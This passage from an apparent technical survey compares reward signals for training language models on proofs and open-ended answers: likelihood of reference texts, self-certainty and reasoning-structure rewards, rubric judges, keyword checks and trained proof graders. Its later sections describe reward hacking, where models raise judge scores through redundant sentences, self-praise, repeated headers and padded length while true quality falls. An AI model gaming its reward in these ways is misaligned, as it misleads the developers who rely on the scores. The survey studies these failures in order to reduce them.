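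Suppose the policy writes two chains, one that plans to factor and one that plans to split into cases. The reference proof has a log-probability of −15 after the factoring plan and −40 after the case plan. With a leave-one-out baseline, the advantages are +25 and −25, which rescaling and clipping turn into +1 and −1. The update makes the case plan less likely, even though that plan leads to a correct proof.

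A large dataset weakens the effect, because the log-likelihood is highest when the model uses each method as often as the references do. But each update still pushes down the probability of whichever method its reference proof happens not to use.

Errors in the reference are more harmful. Suppose the reference contains the false claim that two consecutive integers are both even. If a chain of thought includes the correct observation that exactly one is even, the word "both" becomes less probable and the reward falls. Meanwhile, the supervised term trains the model to write "both". A wrong answer key does similar damage in RLVR, but a proof of several paragraphs has many more places for an error.

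*DARL* measures how much probability a model gives to other wordings of an answer. The researchers had a language model reword the short reference answers in WebInstruct, and they found no errors in 2,000 rewordings that they checked by hand. During training with RLPR's reward, the mean token probability, the model gave both the originals and the rewordings less probability than it did with DARL's reward:

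α · r(a*) + β · Δ, with Δ = max( r(a*) − r(a), 0 )

Here r(a*) is the mean token probability of the reference and r(a) that of the model's own answer. The second term counts only if Δ is at most a tenth of r(a*). If the reference scores 0.80 and the model's answer 0.75, Δ is 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.08. With the default β of 0.01, the second term adds a bonus of 0.0005. This bonus can matter when the replies to a prompt have almost equal rewards, because GRPO magnifies small differences. But the formula doesn't compare the meaning of the two answers, so a wrong answer can earn the bonus too.

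On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a 7-billion-parameter critic model grades, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9 when trained with this reward and 67.5 when trained with RLPR's. The standard instruction-tuned version of the model scored 80.7.

### Which tokens depend on the reasoning

How easy a token is to predict in a long answer usually has little to do with the chain of thought. Once the model has read in the reference proof that one of two consecutive integers is even, it can predict "so the product is even" whatever it wrote in its chain of thought. The chain of thought mainly affects how well the model predicts the step that introduces factoring.

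In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call such tokens reasoning-reflective. In the examples they inspected from four datasets, these tokens typically made up 2–3% of a reference answer, and often less than 1% in contract reviews. In one example, the model had to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one reasoning chain, the model worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, while in another it gave up. A plain average over the tokens scored the second chain higher, because the first made a single token, the number "2", less likely.

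A simple model shows how length causes this. Suppose one token's probability differs by δ between a good and a bad chain, and the other tokens fluctuate independently with standard deviation σ₀. In an average over t tokens, the useful difference is δ/t and the noise is about σ₀/√t, so their ratio is

δ / (σ₀ · √t)

With δ = 0.5 and σ₀ = 0.05, the ratio is 4.1 for a six-token answer and 0.58 for a 300-token proof. If the fluctuations are positively correlated, the ratio falls faster, in proportion to 1/t.

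Xu and colleagues therefore weight each token by how much its probability varies across the chains written for the same prompt. Their reward for chain i, which they call R3, is

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · clip(pᵢⱼ, 0.05, 0.85), with wⱼ = exp(ω·σⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ω·σₖ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of reference token j after chain i and σⱼ is its standard deviation over the chains. The clipping bounds are approximate. They remove small changes in tokens that the model already predicts well, and in tokens so improbable that they mostly reflect style.

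With ω between 1 and 2, as in the experiments, the weighting looks too mild to solve the problem. A standard deviation of 0.3 is large for a probability, but at ω = 2 it gives a token only 1.8 times the weight of one that never varies. If 6 of 300 tokens vary this much, their share of the weight rises from 2.0% to 3.6%. The caption of the worked example describes the scores as log-probabilities, so the code may measure σⱼ on that scale, where values vary much more widely.

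The full method, Direct Reasoning Optimization (DRO), adds two filters. The first drops prompts on which even the most variable tokens vary little, which leaves only 18% of the paper-revision data. The second uses yes/no criteria that the reference model writes for each prompt. It rejects the whole group of replies to a prompt if every reply fails the same criterion, or if the replies with the highest R3 meet too few of the criteria.

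The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-14B model's answer to the untrained model's, in per cent.

| Training | Paper revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the references | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Mean probability | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Rubric scores as the reward | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| R3 with the criteria filter | 61.6 | 56.1 |
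| Full DRO | 63.7 | 57.6 |

On the revision task, clipping accounts for 0.8 points of R3's lead over the mean probability, and the weighting accounts for the other 2.7. DRO also raised the score on contract review from 68.1 to 84.5, compared with 78.2 for the mean probability. The average length of a whole reply on the revision task roughly doubled, from 900 to 1,900 tokens, and the chains did not collapse.

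The evaluation has the same weakness as the reward. In the revision task, the judge sees the author's revision and chooses the candidate that best reflects its changes, so a good revision that made different changes would lose. HealthBench, a medical benchmark built independently of the training data, is a fairer test, and the gain there was smaller, at 0.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

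Without the criteria filter, training on the revision task could end with a model that made no revisions. R3 compares the chains in a group with one another, so it can still rank them when every answer is useless. The filter rejects such groups. When Xu and colleagues instead added the same judgements to the reward as a score, the model again stopped making revisions and the win rate fell to 54.6%.

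### Copying the authors and surpassing them

A model can also raise the likelihood of its training references by memorising them. JEPO's supervised term encourages this directly. DRO has no such term and computes the reward with the reference model, so the policy can't gain by learning to recite the answer after its chain of thought. In principle, the policy could still write memorised passages inside the chain.

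Xu and colleagues checked for copying with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. On the revision task, ROUGE-L rose from 56.4% to 61.7% under DRO. It reached 77.2% when they used ROUGE-L itself as the reward, but the judge then preferred the trained model in only 40.8% of comparisons, so a text can evidently resemble the reference closely without being good. But these figures come from test prompts, so they don't show how much of the training references the model had memorised.

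Likelihood alone also gives a model little reason to write better than the authors of its references. Averaged over the texts that authors might write for a prompt, the log-likelihood is

E[ log π(a* | x) ] = −H(authors) − KL(authors, π)

where H is the entropy of the authors' texts, which training can't change. The maximum comes when the policy writes exactly as the authors do, with the same share of mistakes. From there, a shift towards better proofs lowers the objective. The model may still beat a typical author if different authors make different mistakes, because its most probable proof can be correct even when one reference in ten is wrong.

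In one DRO experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing the best of four with the same judge that later graded the results. On the revision task, the judge preferred these references to the untrained model's answers 58.9% of the time, and preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 57.4% of the time. On medical questions, the figures were 56.5% and 55.1%. On both tasks, the trained model came close to the references but did not surpass them.

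### Whether the chain stays readable and faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the computation that produces the answer. Likelihood rewards do not test for this. If an odd phrase or a string of symbols makes the proof more probable, training reinforces it, whether or not a person could follow it. The risk seems greater when the policy also computes the reward, because training then changes both how chains are generated and how they are scored. A KL penalty keeps the chain close to ordinary text, but only weakly at JEPO's weight of 0.001.

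Xu and colleagues concede that R3 can reward a flawed chain that happens to make the reference more likely. When they scored the reference after the model's whole reply, including its own answer, the results hardly changed (57.5% against 57.8% on revisions). The reward therefore scores whatever text comes before the reference, whether reasoning or a draft answer. They report no test of faithfulness. One test would be to paraphrase each chain and score the reference again. If the likelihood fell sharply even though the argument was the same, the model would be relying on the wording rather than the reasoning.

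### Certainty and agreement

Without a reference answer, the reward has to come from the replies themselves. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. TTRL (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) treats the most common answer among the replies as correct. Intuitor (Zhao and colleagues) rewards certainty, measured by how far the model's next-token predictions are from giving every token the same probability. EMPO rewards low entropy, another measure of certainty.

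Rewarding agreement also rewards any mistake that most replies share, as when three of the four replies to the circle problem end in 35. TTRL also doesn't work on prose proofs, because two proofs almost never match. Certainty is easy to compute for any text, but a model can assign high certainty to a dull or repetitive sentence.

These rewards do surprisingly well on mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 933 problems from past AIME competitions and tested it on four other problem sets. Average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 71.7% with the correct answers as the reward, to 71.5% with EMPO and to 71.1% with TTRL. These are single runs, so the ranking of the three rewards means little.

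Part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the token limit. The limit in training was 8,192 tokens, and the untrained model's replies to the 2025 AIME problems averaged 7,728, so it probably ran out of space on many of them. Every method shortened the replies, which could raise accuracy even if the reward carried no information about correctness.

### Scoring the structure of reasoning

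Wang and colleagues' own method, SARL, ignores the answer and rewards the shape of the chain. They start from earlier findings that successful reasoning tends to resemble a small-world network, in which neighbouring points form tight clusters and any two points are only a few links apart. One update works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight replies to a prompt.
2. The program splits each chain into steps, usually at line breaks.
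3. A separate embedding model turns each step into a vector, so that similar steps get similar vectors.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the steps into groups, such as setting up, calculating and checking. For mathematics, the number of groups is about the square root of the number of steps.
5. The program draws a graph with one node for each group, and links two nodes if the chain ever moves directly between them.
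6. It computes the clustering coefficient C, the share of a node's neighbours that have links to each other, averaged over nodes with at least two neighbours. It also computes L, the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes.
7. The reward is C/2 + 1/(1 + L), and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to update the policy.

A chain of nine steps that sets up a problem, then calculates, then checks has a graph of three nodes in a line. The two end nodes aren't linked, so C = 0. The distances between nodes are 1, 1 and 2, so L = 4/3 and the reward is 0.43. If a final sentence restates the problem, it adds a link from checking to setting up and turns the line into a triangle, with C = 1, L = 1 and a reward of 1. This redundant sentence more than doubles the reward, whether or not the calculation is correct.

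The reward is highest when every pair of nodes is linked, but such a graph is not a small-world network. Wang and colleagues checked 7,680 replies to AIME problems for this exploit and found fully linked graphs in 0.14% of them, though the average share of possible links rose from 13% to 28%. Average accuracy on the four mathematics sets reached 72.2%, slightly higher than with training on correct answers. With a small Llama model, SARL raised accuracy from 18.7% to 20.7%, while training on correct answers raised it to 23.3%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish that the chains are faithful.

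In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) base the reward on the model's internal state instead. After the last token of each reply, they take the vector from which the model would predict the next token and scale it to length 1. They average the vectors in the group, then recompute the average with less weight on vectors far from it, and repeat until it settles. The reply closest to the final average gets a reward of 1, the farthest gets 0, and the others fall in between.

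In an analysis of 1,000 replies to school arithmetic questions, 913 correct replies lay at an average distance of 0.25 from the centre, and 34 incorrect ones at 1.03. But over 90% of the replies were correct, so any measure that favours the majority would have picked them out. The method is a softer form of voting, and replies that share a common mistake could lie just as close to the centre. It also gives at least one reply a 1 and at least one a 0, even if all are equally good.

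The accuracy results are hard to interpret. On MATH, the method scored 78.5% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.1% for a rule-based reward. But the rule-based reward scored 55.6% with a model about a third the size, which suggests that something went wrong with the baseline. On school arithmetic, where the baseline behaves normally, the method leads by 2 to 3 points. All the tests had checkable answers, and the last token of a prose proof may be a poor indicator of whether the argument holds.

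### Do these rewards add anything new?

Training without outside information can't give a model facts it lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain why it can still help. Finding a model's most likely response is computationally hard, but computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. A model may therefore hold knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom brings out. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves probability towards the responses the model is most certain of.

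If the reward is the base model's own log-probability and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose the base model has three replies to the circle problem, ending in 33, 35 and 34, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1 the exponent is 2, and the probability of 33 rises to 66%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 99.6%. If 35 had started at 0.5 and 33 at 0.3, sharpening would have raised the wrong answer, 35, to the same probabilities. Sharpening helps on average only if the most likely reply is usually the right one.

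Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 replies and keeping the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. Their theory also requires coverage, meaning that the base model must give enough probability to its best responses. Deliberate exploration during reinforcement learning can relax this condition, but the goal is still the response that the base model scores highest. Kwiatkowski and colleagues interpret this work as showing that a self-rewarding model can't do better than the best of many attempts by the base model.

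The SARL experiments allow a rough check. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. The untrained model solved 15 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 24. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model reached 61%, more than the 50% the untrained model reached with 256.

This looks like more than sharpening, but it doesn't refute the argument. A reply with a probability of 0.1% has only a 23% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so the base model may have been able to solve the other problems, but only very rarely. It may also have run out of space on them. SARL's structure score comes from outside the model, so it may favour reasoning that is unlikely under the base model.

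### Collapse and open-ended tasks

Sharpening becomes riskier when the model keeps scoring itself as it changes. In the three-reply example, one round with exponent 2 raises the leading reply's share from 50% to 66%. If each new model then supplies the reward for the next round, the share rises to 87% and then to 98%. By then almost all replies are the same, whether right or wrong, so there is little left to compare. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a similar pattern of early success and later collapse for rewards of this kind.

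Rewarding certainty improved scores only slightly on open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues trained on about 3,300 prompts for writing, planning, advice and code, and tested on WildBench, a set of real users' requests for which a language model grades the replies. They compared EMPO and SARL with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They also ran SARL with PPO, an older algorithm that learns its baseline with a separate network. The table shows the change from the untrained model's score under three judges.

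| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL with PPO | +10.4 | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| SARL with GRPO | +9.1 | +5.3 | +1.8 |
| EMPO | −0.7 | −0.1 | −7.1 |
| DPO | +0.4 | −0.2 | −8.0 |

All three judges preferred SARL to the untrained model, so the structure reward improved something. The size of the gain is uncertain because the judges use the scale differently. On AlpacaEval, a second benchmark with an automatic judge, EMPO had a length-corrected score of 27.6%, slightly above SARL's 27.0% with the same algorithm.

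SARL's largest gains on WildBench were in code and mathematics rather than writing. With PPO, the code score rose from 14.7 to 30.1 and the creative-task score from 51.0 to 57.1.

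## Judges, rubrics and reward models for text with many good answers

For requests with many good answers, such as medical advice or a short story, a learned judge can replace a likelihood reward. Developers either train the judge on people's preferences or prompt an existing language model to grade answers, often against a written list of criteria.

### From preferences to a score

A reward model learns from annotators' choices between pairs of replies, as in RLHF. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources because political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second reply.

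The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), instead of a prediction of the next token. Training assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring reply y₁ to reply y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If the Ramaphosa reply scores 2.0 and the Zuma reply 0.5, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 82%. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. This is not a problem for reinforcement learning, because a leave-one-out baseline cancels any amount shared by all replies to a prompt.

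The annotator's choice doesn't show whether the correct name or the polite caveat decided it. A reward model must infer this from many pairs, and it can end up rewarding caveats.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

A reward model needs no reference answers, so developers can use it on any kind of prompt, including mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this to vary the prompts and the reward separately, although the two usually change together. In each run, they used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, WebInstruct questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

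The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, all in per cent. For both of these, a judge model compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval 2 figure includes a correction for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | — | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
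| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| WebInstruct | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| WebInstruct | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH-500, all runs scored within about two points of each other, including the one trained only on chat prompts, without correct answers. A verifier still helped on the hardest problems: on AIME, training with one scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for training on chat prompts with the reward model.

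The open-ended scores depended on both the reward and the training prompts. With a verifier, AlpacaEval scores stayed between 30 and 35. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many WebInstruct prompts, scored 30.3. With the reward model, scores rose as the prompts became more open-ended. On mathematics prompts, training with the reward model scored only 4.4 points higher than training with the verifier, presumably because solutions to competition problems differ little in the qualities a preference model scores.

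These open-ended scores also came from a model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again, the two verifier runs fell to 8.9 and 11.4 on AlpacaEval and the chat run fell to 21.9. The order stayed the same, but the chat run's lead shrank from at least 26 points to about 11. The chat run also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, scoring 77.0 against 62.8 for the run on mathematics with a verifier. Both judges and the reward model could still favor qualities that people would not, and no people graded the replies.

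### Grading against a rubric

A developer can skip the preference data and simply ask a strong language model to rate each reply from 1 to 10. The judge then has to decide for itself what matters. A rubric makes that decision in advance, with a list of criteria for each prompt and a weight for each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training reward:

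r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is its weight. A rubric with the single criterion "the answer matches the reference" gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table uses five of the seven criteria in the published rubric, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each category. Suppose reply A does the calculation, notes how severe the acidosis is, and recommends the full 780 mEq. Reply B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

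| Criterion | Category | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the deficit | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns of the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
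| **Reward** | | | **1.3 / 3.9 = 0.33** | **2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67** |

If these were the only two replies, the leave-one-out advantages would be −0.33 and +0.33, and the update would favour the safer advice.

The wording of a criterion can reverse this result. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that avoiding one earns credit, as the table does. But in the published rubric, the last criterion is "Does not mention the risks", with a weight of −1. If a judge took that wording literally and the weight were +0.9, reply A would earn credit for leaving out the warning and would score 0.56, while reply B would score 0.44.

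In a second version of the method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives each reply one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version needs no numerical weights, and it worked better than separate verdicts on each criterion. It also needs fewer judgements. With 16 replies per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, it takes 16 judgements per prompt instead of 120.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Larger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Rewarding the model by rubric instead of a plain rating raised its scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench replies, so part of that gain could come from learning that judge's preferences. GPQA avoids this problem because its questions are multiple choice.

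A further experiment used 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench itself, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating by a judge that sees the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
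| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer added about 8 points over the plain rating, as did giving it a rubric. A rubric based on the reference added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly beats the judge that sees the reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. Removing the pitfalls from the rubric made no difference, and removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

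A rubric can also be useful where a verifier exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, such as two mistakes that cancel out and leave a correct answer. A verifier that checks only the final answer would miss such mistakes.

### Extracting checks from reference texts

Judging every reply with a language model takes time, and the verdicts can vary. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLVRR, which uses a language model before training instead. The model reads each reference text once and writes checks that an ordinary program can run.

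The content checks start from a few key points that a good reply must cover. For each point, the model picks out keywords of one or two words from the reference. During training, the program finds these keywords in the reply and compares their order with the reference:

content score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference has "partial correction", "150 mEq" and "four hours", in that order. A reply that swaps the first two scores 2/3. A reply that goes through all three twice scores 3/6, so repetition lowers the score. The program averages this score over the key points. With three references per prompt, it takes the best match for each point.

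The style checks are short Python functions that test properties such as length and formatting, and each check has a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 open-ended prompts with several rewards. The figures are averages over five benchmarks of instruction following.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
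| Before training | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Likelihood reward (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of likelihood and judge rewards on longer answers. The likelihood reward beat SFT on the same prompts by less than a point, and the judge and the reward model did slightly better. RLVRR scored highest, but it beat SFT with ten times the data by only 0.6 and 1.3 points, too little to call "substantial", as Jiang and colleagues do. When they counted keywords ignoring order and repetition, the 3B model's average fell to 17.8, because the model wrote very long replies to include more of them.

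Keyword matching works better for advice and explanations than for proofs. A proof that n² + n is even could contain "consecutive integers", "product" and "even" in the right order and still draw a false conclusion. A correct proof by cases would lack most of these words.

### Using a model to judge its own writing

The judge in these methods is usually a stronger or specially trained model. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) instead use the policy's own starting model in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. This can only work if the model is better at recognising good writing than at producing it, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. To measure the gap, they sampled N stories from a model and had the same model choose the best through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, preferred the chosen stories to ordinary samples. Their advantage grew with N and was larger for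 an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

In training, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of replies to a prompt on one criterion at a time. A reply's score on a criterion is the share of the other replies that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. If a reply beats 5 of 7 others on the newest criterion, and 3 and 4 of 7 on two older ones, its reward is

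½ · 5/7 + ¼ · 3/7 + ¼ · 4/7 = 0.61

Motwani and colleagues chose this schedule because, when they trained a model on a single criterion, its stories improved overall until about step 100 and then got worse, while its score on that criterion kept rising.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B model to the original 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than a score from another model, but the annotators didn't compare the method with other training methods. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the full method beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons on one story benchmark, while training with a fixed rubric and absolute scores did so in 57.5%. Pairwise comparison without the gradual schedule reached 69.6%, so pairwise comparison accounts for most of the improvement over the fixed rubric.

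On HealthBench, the schedule mattered more. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for the schedule with absolute scores. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can easily score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" without comparing replies. The full method used the same 13 general criteria for every prompt, and it improved the score slightly more than separate rubrics for each prompt did (13.5%).

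### Training a grader for prose proofs

A model's judgement is less dependable on proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, observed that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a grader, which they call a verifier although it is a language model and can be wrong. The training went as follows:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
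2. A model learned to write an analysis of a proof, with a list of problems and a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians'.
3. Mathematicians then scored some of these analyses, and a second grader, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their scores.
4. The first grader trained again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for its analysis.
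5. A proof-writing model trained with the grader's score as its reward.

Steps 3 and 4 close a loophole in step 2, where a grader could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the grader's scores stayed the same.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the model's reward, and the honesty and quality of its self-assessment made up the other 24%. If the grader scored a proof 0, the model received nothing for claiming that the proof was perfect, but up to 0.24 for describing the flaws correctly.

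As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training data. Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each proof and used the meta-verifier to check any problems found. A proof got the lowest score if enough analyses agreed on a confirmed problem, and a score of 1 if no problem was confirmed. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Repetition helps because if one analysis has only a 5% chance of catching a subtle flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

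At test time, the model wrote 64 proofs of each competition problem, graded each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Tang and colleagues had expected much less of model judges on long text earlier that year.

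In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, using a ready-made judge. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a grading scheme for each of about 5,000 problems that gave up to 7 points for specific steps. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, then graded the proofs against these schemes. In preliminary tests, GPT-OSS-20B did nearly as well as a version six times its size, while Qwen3 models could not apply the schemes reliably. The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens on each problem. It had first learned from 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it also depended indirectly on the earlier grader.

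In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept most of the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward but dropped the self-assessment part. They used this reward to train one of three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. The three versions entered the 2026 IMO together as one system. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

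The system's own graders and a separate panel of models had both estimated about 32 points. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where the model graders gave about four points in total and the official graders gave two. An error of two points in 42 is small, but both sets of model graders made it on the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, which more repetitions would not remove.

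### What each reward requires

The rewards differ in what developers must collect before training and in what the program must compute for each reply.

| Reward | Data | Computation for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a reference | A reference answer for every prompt | One pass of the policy over the reference |
| Reward model | A large set of preference pairs, collected once | One pass of a second model over the reply |
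| Judge with a rubric | Criteria for each prompt, best written from a reference | One written verdict, or one for each criterion |
| RLVRR | References, with keywords and style checks | Text matching and short programs |
| Pairwise self-judging | One general rubric | A comparison with every other reply on each criterion |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 grader | Proofs and analyses that mathematicians have scored | A written analysis of the whole proof |

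The measured differences in running time are modest, because writing the replies takes most of each step. Jiang and colleagues compared several rewards with a random one, which needs no computation. RLVRR added 0.7% to the time per step, the rubric judge 6.0%, RLPR's likelihood reward 6.4% and the reward model 8.3%. The judge's figure leaves out the computation on OpenAI's computers, where the judge, GPT-4o-mini, ran. The likelihood reward needs no such outside computation, but it was no faster than the judge in this comparison.

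The number of verdicts grows faster with pairwise judging. Eight replies form 28 pairs, and judging each pair on all 13 HealthBench criteria takes 364 verdicts per prompt. For larger groups, Motwani and colleagues suggest using a tournament instead of comparing every pair.

Grading proofs can still take a small share of the hardware. Moshkov and colleagues scored 2,048 proofs per update and used 16 of their 272 computing nodes, or about 6%, for the judge. Their run used 1,088 processors, including 64 for the judge, whereas all of the training for *Rubrics as Rewards* ran on eight, with the judging done elsewhere.

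## How models exploit learned rewards, and what reduces it

A judge or a reward model turns a long reply into a number, and training raises that number whether or not the replies get better. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality that it should measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

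J(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is the true quality of reply y, B is the judge's bias towards certain features of a text, and ε is random error. Hacking occurs when average B rises during training while average r_true stays level or falls.

Random error in a learned reward largely averages out over many updates, and a bias that adds the same amount to every reply cancels in the leave-one-out baseline. Biases that favour some replies over others do the damage. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 when a reply ends with a sentence praising the reply. A reply of quality 0.5 with such a sentence scores 0.7 and beats a reply of quality 0.6 without one, so the update makes the worse reply more probable. Once every reply ends this way, the bonus cancels too, but the model keeps adding the sentence because a reply without it would score 0.2 lower.

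Policies can exploit verifiers too, but a judge of prose has many more weaknesses, and nobody has a full list of them.

### Rising scores and falling quality

In a 2023 paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a learned reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, but a better measure of quality, which they called the gold score, rose at first and then fell.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 hard HealthBench prompts. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the score from the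 stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then the replies consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all ran to the length limit.

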